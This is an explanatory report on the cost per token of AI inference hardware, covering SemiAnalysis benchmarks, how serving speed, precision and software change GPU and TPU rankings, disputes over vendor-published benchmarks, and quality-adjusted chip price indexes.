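cost per million tokens = dollars per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis tested a GB300 rack on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters. At 100 tokens per second per user, each GPU handled 4,920 tokens per second. At SemiAnalysis' ownership cost of $2.31 per GPU per hour, a million tokens cost $0.13 ($2.31 ÷ 17.712 million tokens). At 200 tokens per second per user, each GPU handled only 1,034 tokens per second, and the cost rose to $0.62. Doubling the speed cut tokens per dollar from 7.7 million to 1.6 million. Both costs assume the GPU is never idle.

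Model developers already charge extra for speed. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times as fast as normal and cost 6 to 12 times as much. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) shows that the same hardware can serve a model at different speeds and costs. On B200s running DeepSeek R1, going from 50 to 125 tokens per second per user raised the cost sevenfold, from about $0.56 to about $4 per million output tokens.

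### How InferenceX works

Chen and colleagues launched SemiAnalysis' benchmark InferenceMAX, now called InferenceX, in October 2025. It started with three open models: Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120B. It used three types of request. Requests with about 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out (1k/1k) represented chat, 1k/8k requests represented reasoning, and 8k/1k requests represented summarizing.

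The test program sends random tokens and keeps a fixed number of requests in progress. It starts with a few requests, then repeats the test with 8, 16, 32, 64 and more. Each run gives one speed and one throughput. SemiAnalysis originally ran the tests every night but now repeats them only when a configuration changes. It links each result to a public record of the run, so outsiders can check the settings.

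Chen and colleagues priced the results for a hyperscaler that owns its GPUs, a neocloud that owns them, and a customer who rents them for three years. The current site offers both ownership costs for large hyperscalers and rental prices. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the GB300 costs 2.8 times as much per hour as the H100 to rent at retail but 1.97 times as much to own, so the newer chip's advantage in tokens per dollar is about 30% smaller for a renter than for an owner.

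### How rankings change with speed

In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared B200s in ordinary eight-GPU servers with GB200s in racks of 72. The two chips have nearly the same silicon. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had almost no advantage, and its tokens were more expensive than the server's.

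The reason is how the GPUs share the model. DeepSeek R1 has 256 sub-networks, or experts, in each of its mixture-of-experts layers, and each token uses eight of them. If an operator spreads the model over 64 GPUs instead of eight, each GPU holds four experts per layer instead of 32, which leaves more memory for users' KV caches. Each expert also handles tokens from more users every time the GPU reads it from memory. But the GPUs have to exchange data constantly, and this is much faster inside the rack. Links there carry 900 gigabytes per second per GPU, compared with at most 100 between servers. When each user receives tokens at high speed, the system serves so few users that eight GPUs are enough and the rack's extra links go unused.

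A comparison should use a speed that customers want. Chen and colleagues warn that a fourfold lead at 5 tokens per second per user means little if that speed is too slow for a chatbot. In February, Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of DeepSeek R1 served it at about 35 tokens per second per user, although one offered 167.

Another problem is that some chips can't reach very high speeds. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gave costs at 200 tokens per second per user. On 8k/1k requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB200 rack cost $5.92 per million tokens, 2.75 times as much as a B200 server, and AMD's MI355X couldn't reach that speed. When a chip can't reach the chosen speed, an analyst should report "not reached" rather than a very large ratio.

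### From random prompts to recorded agents

Random prompts make a test easy to repeat, but they leave out the large saving from reusing the KV cache. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, including the files it has read. If the provider has kept the KV cache from the previous turn, it needs to process only the new text. Patel and Li (2026), in *Benchmarking Inference Engines on Agentic Workloads*, point out that fixed-length tests such as InferenceX's differ greatly from agentic work.

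SemiAnalysis added a more realistic test in August 2026, which Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) describe in *AgentX*. They built it from 393 of the company's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. vLLM (2026), which develops open software for serving models, reports that the median session had 43 turns and that more than 96% of the input could come from the cache.

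AgentX replaces the original text with synthetic tokens but keeps the length of each request, the overlap between requests, and the pauses while the agent uses its tools. It also reproduces the side tasks that an agent hands to "subagents," since these can suddenly multiply the number of requests. Each simulated user sends a request only after the requests that it depends on have finished.

The new test made memory more important. With 384 sessions running at once, a B300 server found 91% of its input in GPU memory. A B200 server, whose GPUs have a third less memory, found only 73% with 196 sessions and had to fetch nearly 20% from the slower memory of its host processors. (The B300 also costs more, so the two were about equal per dollar over much of the curve.)

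Racks lost some of their lead. On MiniMax M3, a model with about 430 billion parameters, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks. The software that directs requests inside the rack had become a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the programs that spread this model over many GPUs. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis found that the GB300 rack was cheaper at 111 tokens per second per user and the B300 server was cheaper at 151.

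AgentX also gives much lower costs. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* reported a cost of $0.007 per million tokens for Qwen3.5 on a B200 with AgentX and $0.044 with 8k/1k requests, both at 100 tokens per second per user. The chip was the same, but most of the AgentX tokens came from the cache and needed little computation.

Long prompts and short answers also make the TTFT matter more. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a speed that includes the wait:

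effective tokens per second = output tokens ÷ (TTFT + output tokens ÷ interactivity)

If an answer of 444 tokens arrives at 100 tokens per second after a wait of 5 seconds, the effective speed is 47 tokens per second. Engineers can sometimes raise throughput by lengthening this wait. Quilici and colleagues report a change to SGLang, another serving program, that raised output throughput by 141% on AgentX while the median TTFT rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A comparison at equal interactivity would show a large improvement but leave out the longer wait, which might make the service worse for users.

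### A single reference speed

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, has published a simpler measure. It divides a system's rental price by its throughput at 30 output tokens per second per query. According to Aigazine, the company's results for Llama 3.3 70B were $1.06 per million tokens on the H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e.

A dollar therefore bought about a fifth as many tokens on the TPU v6e as on the H100, although by Epoch AI's figures, the TPU has 5.9 times the H100's TPP per dollar. One reason is that the rental price includes Google's markup and Epoch AI's price doesn't. The software for running Llama on TPUs may also have been less well tuned.

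Several Nvidia systems, including both Hopper and Blackwell chips, fell between $1.06 and $1.45, so this measure shows little gain between the two generations. This is unsurprising because rental prices adjust until old and new chips offer similar value, and 30 tokens per second is slow enough for an H100 to serve many users. Llama 70B also fits on a few GPUs and gains little from running on a full rack. Measuring at a single speed gives a convenient ranking but can't show whether that ranking would change at a higher speed.

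Artificial Analysis has since moved closer to SemiAnalysis' approach. Its agent benchmark launched on June 12, 2026, according to Vaughan (2026) in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*. The benchmark replays real coding sessions, and Artificial Analysis plots throughput per megawatt against output speed (*AA-AgentPerf*). An analyst has to add prices to get tokens per dollar.

### How a comparison can go wrong

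Many comparisons run the two chips at different precisions. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, serving DeepSeek R1 on a GB300 at about 96 tokens per second per user costs $0.116 per million tokens in FP8 and $0.052 in FP4. Switching to FP4 therefore makes the GB300 look 2.2 times better against an H100, which has no FP4. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* finds that a B300 in FP4 delivers 12 times as much per dollar as an H100, and notes that the two setups differ in both hardware and format.

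Software can matter even more. With multi-token prediction, a model guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them all in one step, so it reads its parameters less often. Patel and colleagues found that this cut the cost of DeepSeek R1 on a GB300 from $2.35 to $0.11 at 150 tokens per second per user. An analyst who used it on only one of two identical chips would find a 21-fold difference in cost.

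Engineers also spend more time tuning for new chips than for old ones. On AgentX with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* gives costs of $0.081 for the GB300 and about $4.80 for the H200, a ratio of nearly 60. But Quilici and colleagues say that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's developers had focused on tuning this model for Hopper chips. Tuning can also differ between similar new chips. For DeepSeek R1 at 50 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists $0.10 on the B200, with 350 configurations tested, and $0.35 on the B300, with 129. The B300 isn't a worse chip, so its best configuration probably hadn't been tested.

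The cost per token also depends on which tokens are counted. An 8k/1k request has about nine tokens in total for each output token, so dividing its cost by output tokens alone makes a token appear about nine times as expensive as dividing by all tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives $4.38 per million tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, while another of its pages gives $0.44 at 45. The higher figure most likely counts only output tokens.

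Caching makes this problem much worse. One example request in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* has 234,900 cached tokens, 1,600 new input tokens and 390 output tokens. At $0.007 per million tokens of all kinds, the request costs about $0.0017, which is $4.25 per million output tokens. Both per-million figures are correct, but an analyst can't compare either one with a result that counts tokens differently. A test that ignores caching overstates what an agent's requests cost.

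For systems that use separate GPUs for prefill and decode, SemiAnalysis calculates output throughput per decode GPU. If half the GPUs do prefill, this doubles the apparent output per GPU compared with a system in which every GPU does both jobs. An analyst should divide by all the GPUs the operator pays for.

A throughput test can also rate a system as fast when its answers are wrong. Quilici and colleagues describe an error that put cached data in the wrong place when separate GPUs handled prefill and decode. In a test with a 127,500-token prompt, the system answered correctly 2 times out of 128 before a fix and all 128 times after it. Patel and colleagues had added accuracy checks by February, but they used GSM8K, whose school math problems are too easy to reveal small accuracy losses in modern models. DeepSeek R1 scored slightly higher in FP8 than in FP4 on that test, and the loss could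 be larger on harder work.

### The GB300 and the H100 at three speeds

The best-matched results compare the two chips on DeepSeek R1 with both running in FP8. SemiAnalysis gives the 8k/1k results, and its *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives the 1k/1k results. Costs are per million tokens, including input tokens, and are based on SemiAnalysis' hourly ownership costs.

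| Request | Tokens per second per user | Cost on H100 | Cost on GB300 | Tokens per dollar, GB300 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k/1k | 45 | $0.439 | $0.074 | 6× |
| 8k/1k | 71 | $1.158 | $0.090 | 13× |
| 8k/1k | 97 | $2.106 | $0.116 | 18× |
| 1k/1k | 40 | $1.195 | $0.080 | 15× |
| 1k/1k | 70 | $4.201 | $0.182 | 23× |
| 1k/1k | 99 | $13.922 | $0.286 | 49× |

SemiAnalysis describes the GB300 as "496% cheaper" than the H100 at 45 tokens per second per user. This figure means that the H100 costs 496% more than the GB300, so the GB300 is 83% cheaper.

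The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's peak in FP8 and costs 1.97 times as much per hour, so its data sheet suggests that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much. The measured ratio at 97 tokens per second per user is 14 times higher than that. Much of the difference comes from comparing the chips near the H100's top speed. The imaginary GPU from earlier, which needs 10 milliseconds per step plus 0.1 per user, shows why. Suppose a new GPU is 2.5 times as fast at both:

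| Tokens per second per user | Old GPU's output | New GPU's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 | 24,000 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 |

The new GPU is 2.5 times as fast in every respect, but it produces 16 times as many tokens at 90 tokens per second per user, because at that speed the old one has almost no time left for additional users. The real H100 shows the same pattern, with the tested system serving about 605 users on 1k/1k requests at 40 tokens per second each but only about 8 at 99.

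The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its costs help show how much of the gap comes from memory. SemiAnalysis puts them at $0.191, $0.348 and $0.447 for the same 8k/1k requests in FP8.

| Tokens per second per user | H200 relative to H100, per dollar | GB300 relative to H200, per dollar | GB300 relative to H100, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.3× | 2.6× | 6× |
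| 71 | 3.3× | 3.9× | 13× |
| 97 | 4.7× | 3.9× | 18× |

The H200's advantage is large partly because of the model's size. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB in FP8. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, so the model doesn't fit in one server and the GPUs have to communicate over slower links. Eight H200s have enough memory to hold it. Wccftech's *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100* describes a test in which the same model needed 16 H100s but only four GB300s. The gap would probably be smaller for a smaller model.

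The rack also increases tokens per dollar at some speeds. SemiAnalysis finds that in FP4 a dollar buys 1.5 times as many tokens on a GB300 rack as on B300 servers at about 95 tokens per second per user, 2.7 times as many at 167, and about the same number at 240.

The effect of software is harder to separate from that of hardware. SemiAnalysis' H100 results come from six days in February 2026, and engineers kept tuning software for newer chips after that. But the gap was already large in February. Patel and colleagues found that a GB300 produced up to 65 times as many tokens per GPU as an H100 with both in FP8, even though the H100 used multi-token prediction and spread the model over several servers. So most of the 18-fold advantage is probably due to memory and faster links, and it is larger because the H100 is close to its limit.

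For a provider serving a large model at an ordinary speed, a reasonable estimate of the newer chip's advantage is sixfold with long prompts and 15-fold with short ones. If the provider can use FP4 without hurting its answers, the advantage is larger, reaching 40-fold with long prompts at about 96 tokens per second per user. A customer renting at AWS's short-term rates, where the newer chip costs about 2.4 times as much, would get about five times as many tokens per dollar at 45 tokens per second per user and 15 times as many at 97. An H200 owner deciding whether to upgrade should expect a gain of about 2.6 to 3.9 times in FP8.

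## Judging benchmark comparisons run by vendors

Chipmakers publish many of the speed comparisons that buyers see. A vendor can measure everything accurately and still decide the winner by choosing the software, the number format or the number of users. In December 2023, AMD and Nvidia published conflicting results for the same two chips within nine days.

### The MI300X against the H100

When it launched the MI300X on December 6, AMD (2023) compared a server of eight MI300Xs with a server of eight H100s. It reported up to 1.6 times the H100's throughput on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. AMD picked the batch size (the number of requests processed together) that gave each server its highest throughput, which favors the chip with more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 GB, which leaves 288 GB for users' KV caches on eight H100s and about 1,180 GB on eight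 MI300Xs. SemiAnalysis called the advantage real but an edge case.

AMD also tested Llama 2 70B with one request at a time, using 2,048 input tokens and 128 output tokens. With vLLM and FP16 on both servers, the MI300X was 1.4 times as fast as the H100. SemiAnalysis found this plausible because the MI300X's memory is about 60% faster. It added that Nvidia's own serving software, TensorRT-LLM, had somewhat lower latency on the H100 than vLLM.

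Nvidia reran the Llama test with TensorRT-LLM in FP8 and wrote that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster." It is unclear whether this meant twice as fast as the H100 in AMD's test or twice as fast as the MI300X. If it meant the first, the H100 was about 1.4 times as fast as the MI300X (2 divided by AMD's claimed speedup of 1.4). Nvidia estimated the MI300X's speed without testing one, by running vLLM on its own H100s and multiplying the result by AMD's claimed speedup.

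Nvidia also changed how many requests the server processed at once. Processing one at a time, the server took 1.7 seconds per request, or about 0.6 requests per second. With 2.5 seconds allowed per response, it could process 14 together and finish more than five per second. Real services work more like the second case, but Nvidia had no MI300X result under the same time limit, so readers couldn't tell from the higher figure which chip was faster.

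On December 15, AMD objected that Nvidia had switched software, compared FP8 with FP16 and converted AMD's response times into throughput. AMD then published three new results.

| Published by | MI300X setup | H100 setup | Faster chip on Llama 2 70B, one request at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, December 6 | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X, 1.4× |
| Nvidia | Estimated from AMD's claim | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | H100, 1.4× or 2× |
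| AMD, December 15 | vLLM, FP16 | vLLM, FP16 | MI300X, 2.1× |
| AMD, December 15 | vLLM, FP16 | TensorRT-LLM, FP16 | MI300X, 1.3× |
| AMD, December 15 | vLLM, FP16 | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | MI300X, by a small margin |

AMD and Nvidia agreed about the H100 more than their headlines suggest. AMD's figures imply that the H100 ran about 1.6 times as fast with TensorRT-LLM as with vLLM in FP16 (2.1 ÷ 1.3), and up to about twice as fast in FP8. But new software had made the MI300X about 1.5 times as fast since November (2.1 ÷ 1.4), and Nvidia's estimate relied on the older result. AMD's newer result used a pre-release version of ROCm, its GPU software.

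The MI300X and H100 were close in later tests. In an MLPerf round in August 2024, eight MI300Xs produced 23,514 tokens per second on Llama 2 70B in the offline scenario, slightly fewer than eight H100s, according to TechSpot. SemiAnalysis has since compared the chips on Llama 3.3 70B. At 38 tokens per second per user, the H100 is 3% faster but the MI300X is 19% cheaper per token. At 78 tokens per second per user, the H100 is 27% faster and also slightly cheaper.

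The winner also depends on how the customer pays. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Nvidia always beat AMD on performance per dollar for rentals of under six months, because few clouds offered AMD's chips and those that did charged high prices.

An unusual choice of software can produce a large lead. AMD reports up to 213% more throughput than the H100 on Llama 3.1 70B with llama.cpp, a program best known for running models on personal computers. A company serving that model on H100s would have little reason to use llama.cpp.

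### SemiAnalysis' test and AMD's reply

Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested the chips' training performance over five months. In large 16-bit matrix multiplications, the H100 reached about 73% of its peak speed, and the MI300X was 14% slower than the H100 despite having a higher peak. In FP8, the MI300X was 22% slower.

Four models were trained with four versions of AMD's software: the public release, a public test version, a custom build by AMD's engineers and an experimental build. In 16-bit training on a single server, the H100 and H200 beat the MI300X on every model with the first three versions. With the experimental build, the MI300X won on both Llama models but lost to the H100 on the other two.

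SemiAnalysis had asked both companies for final fixes by November 25. Shortly before the planned publication on December 20, AMD asked for a delay so SemiAnalysis could include the experimental build. SemiAnalysis agreed but told readers to judge by the public releases, which it had used for all of Nvidia's results. The MI300X was cheaper to own, but with public software it delivered less training per dollar of total cost of ownership. Custom development builds changed that result.

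Several teams of AMD engineers fixed bugs during SemiAnalysis's test, while Nvidia assigned one engineer, whom SemiAnalysis barely needed. SemiAnalysis also found mistakes in the test itself, including a wrong formula for the operations per token, and reran it. It published the code, which makes any remaining errors easier for others to find.

AMD (2024) replied within days and didn't dispute the measurements. It acknowledged "some gaps in our training ecosystem support" and promised easier setup and training software updates every two weeks. It also pointed out that Microsoft and Meta were using the MI300X for inference, which SemiAnalysis had not yet covered.

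### Nvidia's GPUs against Google's TPUs

In November 2025, a report that Google was offering TPUs to Meta sent Nvidia's shares down. Nvidia responded, without including a measurement, that it was "a generation ahead of the industry," according to Fortune (2025). A Google spokesman, also without including a measurement, told CNBC that demand was accelerating for both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, Windows Central reported.

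In April 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had "the best performance per TCO in the world, bar none," and that TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips would not show up at public benchmarks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Says 'Not One Company' Can Match NVIDIA's Performance Per Dollar* (2026). MBI Deep Dives' *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser* reports that he also said a cost advantage for TPUs made "absolutely zero sense."

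In *Jensen Huang*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang argued that better manufacturing improves chips by only about 25% a year. He said larger gains require new algorithms, which are easier to develop on a programmable GPU. As evidence, he cited a SemiAnalysis finding that Blackwell was fifty times better than Hopper.

That finding compares two Nvidia chips, so it doesn't support a claim about TPUs, and it doesn't measure performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis had reported a gap of "up to 55x" between the H100 and the GB200 rack at 75 tokens per second per user. In the FP8 comparison with long prompts, the GB300 produced only 6 to 18 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100.

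The first outside results for Google's TPU v7 came in September 2026. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, ran Qwen3.5 in FP8 with requests of 8k input tokens and 1k output tokens. At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. At 20 tokens per second, the TPU delivered 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200 and almost twice as many as the B300. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

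These results contradict Huang's claim only under conditions that favored the TPU. The TPU v7 has no native FP4, and its software for outside customers wasn't yet optimized for multi-token prediction or separate prefill and decode chips. SemiAnalysis also tested the B200 and B300 without those features. Nvidia kept its lead when its GPUs could use FP4. A GB300 rack with separate prefill and decode was about 30% better per dollar than the TPU at medium response times. Google had also chosen which model and request length to optimize first. Its software was still in private beta, so most outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

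By November, SemiAnalysis listed a cost of $0.044 for a B200 running the same model at the same request length and speed. That is a quarter of the TPU's September figure, probably because the B200 used FP4 and better software. Matched settings are useful for comparing hardware, but a buyer who can use each chip's best settings should compare the chips at those settings.

The results above also depend on the cost basis, which is the TPU's cost to an outside buyer. At Google's own cost of $1.03 per chip-hour, about 15% lower, the TPU's lead at 20 tokens per second grows to 1.8 times over the B200 and 2.3 times over the B300.

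### What each company chose to show in April 2026

Companies choose which MLPerf results to advertise as well as which tests to enter. The Decoder reports that after Inference v6.0, Nvidia emphasized DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It advertised 2.49 million tokens per second from 288 GPUs on DeepSeek-R1, a test that AMD had skipped. Nvidia also counted 291 MLPerf wins since 2018, nine times as many as all its rivals combined. That total partly reflects how many tests Nvidia enters, and it was the only company to enter every new test in this round.

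AMD emphasized eight-GPU servers, where Nvidia gets no benefit from its 72-GPU racks. The table shows AMD's figures for the MI355X's throughput as a percentage of each Nvidia chip's.

| Test | Compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 119% | 104% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, offline | 111% | 91% |
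| GPT-OSS-120B, server | 115% | 82% |

The MI355X matched or beat the B200 on four of the five tests but beat the B300 on only one. AMD also announced that it had passed a million tokens per second with up to 94 GPUs. It used Llama 2 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, so the figure isn't comparable with Nvidia's 2.49 million.

Intel submitted benchmark results for workstation graphics cards and claimed that its Arc Pro B70 delivered up to 1.8 times the performance of its own B60. It also advertised that it was the only server CPU maker to submit CPU-only results, so there were no competitors' results to compare them with.

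### How independent the outside tests are

SemiAnalysis relies on the companies whose chips it tests. For the first release of InferenceX in October 2025, AMD provided Chen and colleagues with GPUs, and Nvidia gave them access to B200s and a GB200 rack. The team asked both companies to submit settings close to those in each company's own public guides. In July, it had told both which serving software it planned to use, giving them about three months to prepare.

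The rules of that release were unclear about warm-up runs. A server is slow at first because it has to compile some of its programs, and Nvidia's DeepSeek settings included a warm-up phase to do this before the timed test. AMD, which hadn't realized it could do the same, noticed late in development and asked whether warm-up was allowed. All sides agreed to ban warm-up for the time being and to make the DeepSeek test up to five times as long. Chen and colleagues accepted the blame for the confusion.

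A longer test reduces the effect of a slow start. If compiling takes one minute and the rest of the test takes five, measured throughput is 17% too low. The error falls to 4% if the rest takes 25 minutes. Allowing warm-up might have been more realistic, because operators often warm up a server before it serves users.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, used the results to point to her GPUs' competitive TCO, and Huang used them to claim "unmatched performance per dollar" for Nvidia's racks. In one comparison, AMD's MI325X produced cheaper tokens than the H200 when both ran vLLM, but the H200's tokens were cheaper when it ran TensorRT-LLM. Switching from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM had also decided much of the argument in 2023.

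Rivalry between vendors limits some of their influence, as AMD's question about warm-up shows. A greater weakness is that a chip may be missing from a comparison, or perform poorly in it, if its maker doesn't help. Chen and colleagues expected to add TPUs and Trainium within two months, but the first TPU results took eleven months and hundreds of hours of engineering.

### Whether vendor tuning is fair

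Tests with untuned software can understate the performance a buyer will get over the years of owning a chip. The MI300X's 1.5-fold gain in late 2023 took only weeks. The largest buyers can also tune the software themselves. Patel pointed out in the interview with Huang that the biggest cloud companies have the resources to write their own low-level programs.

Most buyers can't reproduce the tuned setups that vendors use in benchmarks. AMD's custom build took about five hours to compile, and Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.9% of users would never install such software from source code. Good training speeds on AMD's chips also required a tuning step that took one to two hours and had to be repeated after even minor code changes. Patel and colleagues said that MLPerf entries, too, often depend on settings an average user wouldn't adopt.

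A laboratory buying tens of thousands of chips should look at tuned results, and a company renting one server should look at results from public software. If both are available, the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much engineering a buyer would need to do.

### A checklist

The eight questions below start with the problems most likely to make a comparison meaningless. The example is AMD's claim that eight MI355Xs reached 119% of the performance of eight B200s on the interactive Llama 2 70B test in April 2026.

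1. Did both chips run the same model and give equally good answers? Apparently yes. The Decoder identifies only AMD's video entry as outside the Closed division, whose rules cover both.
2. Did they use the same precision, or is there a stated reason for a difference? The percentages don't show this. Both chips support 4-bit formats, so a buyer should check the published entries.
3. Did both sides use the best available software? AMD probably did, since it was promoting this result. Nvidia was concentrating on the GB300 and newer models, so the B200 may have had less attention.
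4. Did each user get the same speed? Both systems had to meet the same minimum. But 119% is the best of three Llama results, whose geometric mean is 105%.
5. Are the costs on the same basis? AMD's percentages include no costs. At 119%, the MI355X is better value only if an hour on it costs less than 1.19 times as much as an hour on a B200. Its rated power is also 40% higher, so it does about 15% less work per rated watt.
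6. Are the systems the same size? Yes, but the result says little about racks. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *AMD Advancing AI*, judged that the MI355X could compete with eight-GPU B200 servers on small and medium models, but not with GB200 racks on frontier models.
7. Are the results from the same date? Yes, but the B200 was no longer Nvidia's newest chip. Against the B300, AMD's lead on this test was 4%. AMD also cited a later result of 108% of the B200's performance, which MLCommons hadn't verified.
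8. Can other people reproduce the result? Probably. Nine partners entered systems with AMD chips, and their scores were within 4% of AMD's own.

AMD's claim is good evidence that the two servers perform about equally well on an older model. A buyer still needs an hourly price for each server to find out which is better value.

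## Adjusting chip prices for quality in official statistics

A price index has to compare like with like, but last year's products are often no longer on sale. If this year's accelerator costs 20% more than last year's and does twice the work, the price per unit of work has fallen by 40%. A quality-adjusted price index should show that fall, whereas an index of sticker prices would show a 20% rise.

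### The matched-model method

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the producer price index (PPI), which measures the prices that domestic producers receive. The traditional way to keep quality constant is to compare each product only with itself. A statistician takes the products on sale in two consecutive periods, calculates each one's price change, and averages the changes. A new product therefore affects the index only from its second period on sale.

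Suppose a company releases three chips in three years, each twice as fast as the last, and never changes a price:

| Chip | Performance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Withdrawn |
| B | 200 | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| C | 400 | – | – | $10,000 |
| Lowest price per unit of performance | | $100 | $50 | $25 |
| Matched-model index | | 100 | 100 | 100 |

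Only chip A is on sale in both of the first two years, and its price doesn't change. The same is true of chip B in the next two years. So the index stays at 100, even though the price per unit of performance falls by 75%.

The matched-model method works if sellers cut the prices of old chips when better ones arrive. If the company had halved A's price when B came out, and B's when C came out, the index would have fallen to 50 and then 25. Intel used to do something like this. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop microprocessor it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of its release, but did so for only about 20% of those it introduced from 2010 to 2012. In 2017, Intel replaced a $182 chip with a faster one at the same price, an improvement that a matched-model index would miss (Adams and Sawyer,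 2024, *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*).

The problem is milder for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell by about 7% a year from 2023 to 2025. A matched-model index would include that fall but miss any gain buyers made by switching to Blackwell.

### Hedonic regression

Hedonic regression compares different products by estimating how much buyers pay for quality. In its simplest form, an analyst pools the prices of chips from two years and fits this equation:

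ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(performance) + *d* × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second) + error

The coefficient *b* is the percentage by which price rises when performance rises by 1%. The coefficient *d* is the change in log price between the two years for chips of equal performance, so the quality-adjusted price change is e^*d* − 1. For a longer series, the analyst can add a variable for each year or chain two-year regressions together.

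Here are four imaginary accelerators:

| Chip | Year | Price | Peak teraFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $10,000 | 250 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 1 | $20,000 | 500 | 2 | 200 |
| C | 2 | $15,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 300 |
| D | 2 | $30,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 600 |

Within each year, a chip that is twice as good costs twice as much, so *b* is 1 for all three measures. Prices are 1.5 times as high in the second year, and *d* is the log of 1.5 minus the log of the improvement:

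| Measure of quality | Improvement | *d* | Quality-adjusted price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak teraFLOP/s | 4× | −0.98 | −63% |
| Benchmark score | 3× | −0.69 | −50% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2× | −0.29 | −25% |

All three regressions fit the four prices perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit which measure is right. Putting all three measures into one regression wouldn't help either, because they rise together within each year.

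Using launch prices, Epoch AI estimates that the H100 delivers 17 times the computation per dollar of the P100, released six years earlier. But a hedonic index based on memory bandwidth could show almost no progress over that period. The P100 had 732 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for $5,700, or 0.13 gigabytes per second per dollar, while the H100 had 3,350 for $34,000, or 0.10. The average for GPUs with high-bandwidth memory in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is 0.12.

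The measured fall in price also depends on *b*. Dividing price by FLOP/s, as most studies of AI hardware do, amounts to assuming that *b* is 1. If *b* were 0.5, meaning that each doubling of peak speed raised the price by only 41%, the 63% fall in the example would be 25%.

### The evidence from microprocessors

Byrne and colleagues applied the method to Intel's desktop microprocessors, using wholesale list prices from 1999 to 2013. They measured quality with scores from SPEC, a nonprofit that times processors on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. Scores were available for 177 of the chips, about half.

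They preferred to use only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. Intel may have given large customers growing discounts on older chips, which would make the later list prices too high, or it may have charged the full price and sold few of them, which would mean those prices deserved little weight. Nobody outside Intel could tell which happened, but using early prices avoids most of the problem in either case.

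| Yearly price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, early prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |

A fall of 42% a year means that a dollar buys twice as much performance every 1.3 years. At 6%, doubling takes 11 years. (The economists' earlier version, *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), gives 43% and 8% for 2008 to 2013, so both pairs of figures are in circulation.)

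The regression in the third row uses specifications such as clock speed and number of cores instead of SPEC scores. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004 because chips were getting too hot, and Intel improved performance in other ways. Byrne and colleagues argue that the specifications missed much of that improvement.

The PPI's estimate of a 6% annual fall was almost certainly too low, because list prices of newly introduced chips were falling by 11% a year even before any adjustment for quality. But the estimate of 42% looks too high. The estimates for single pairs of years range from 22% to 64%, and without the largest, for 2010 to 2011, the average is 32%. Dividing price by performance also gives a slower fall of about 31% a year, since performance rose by about 29% a year after 2004 while list prices fell by 11%.

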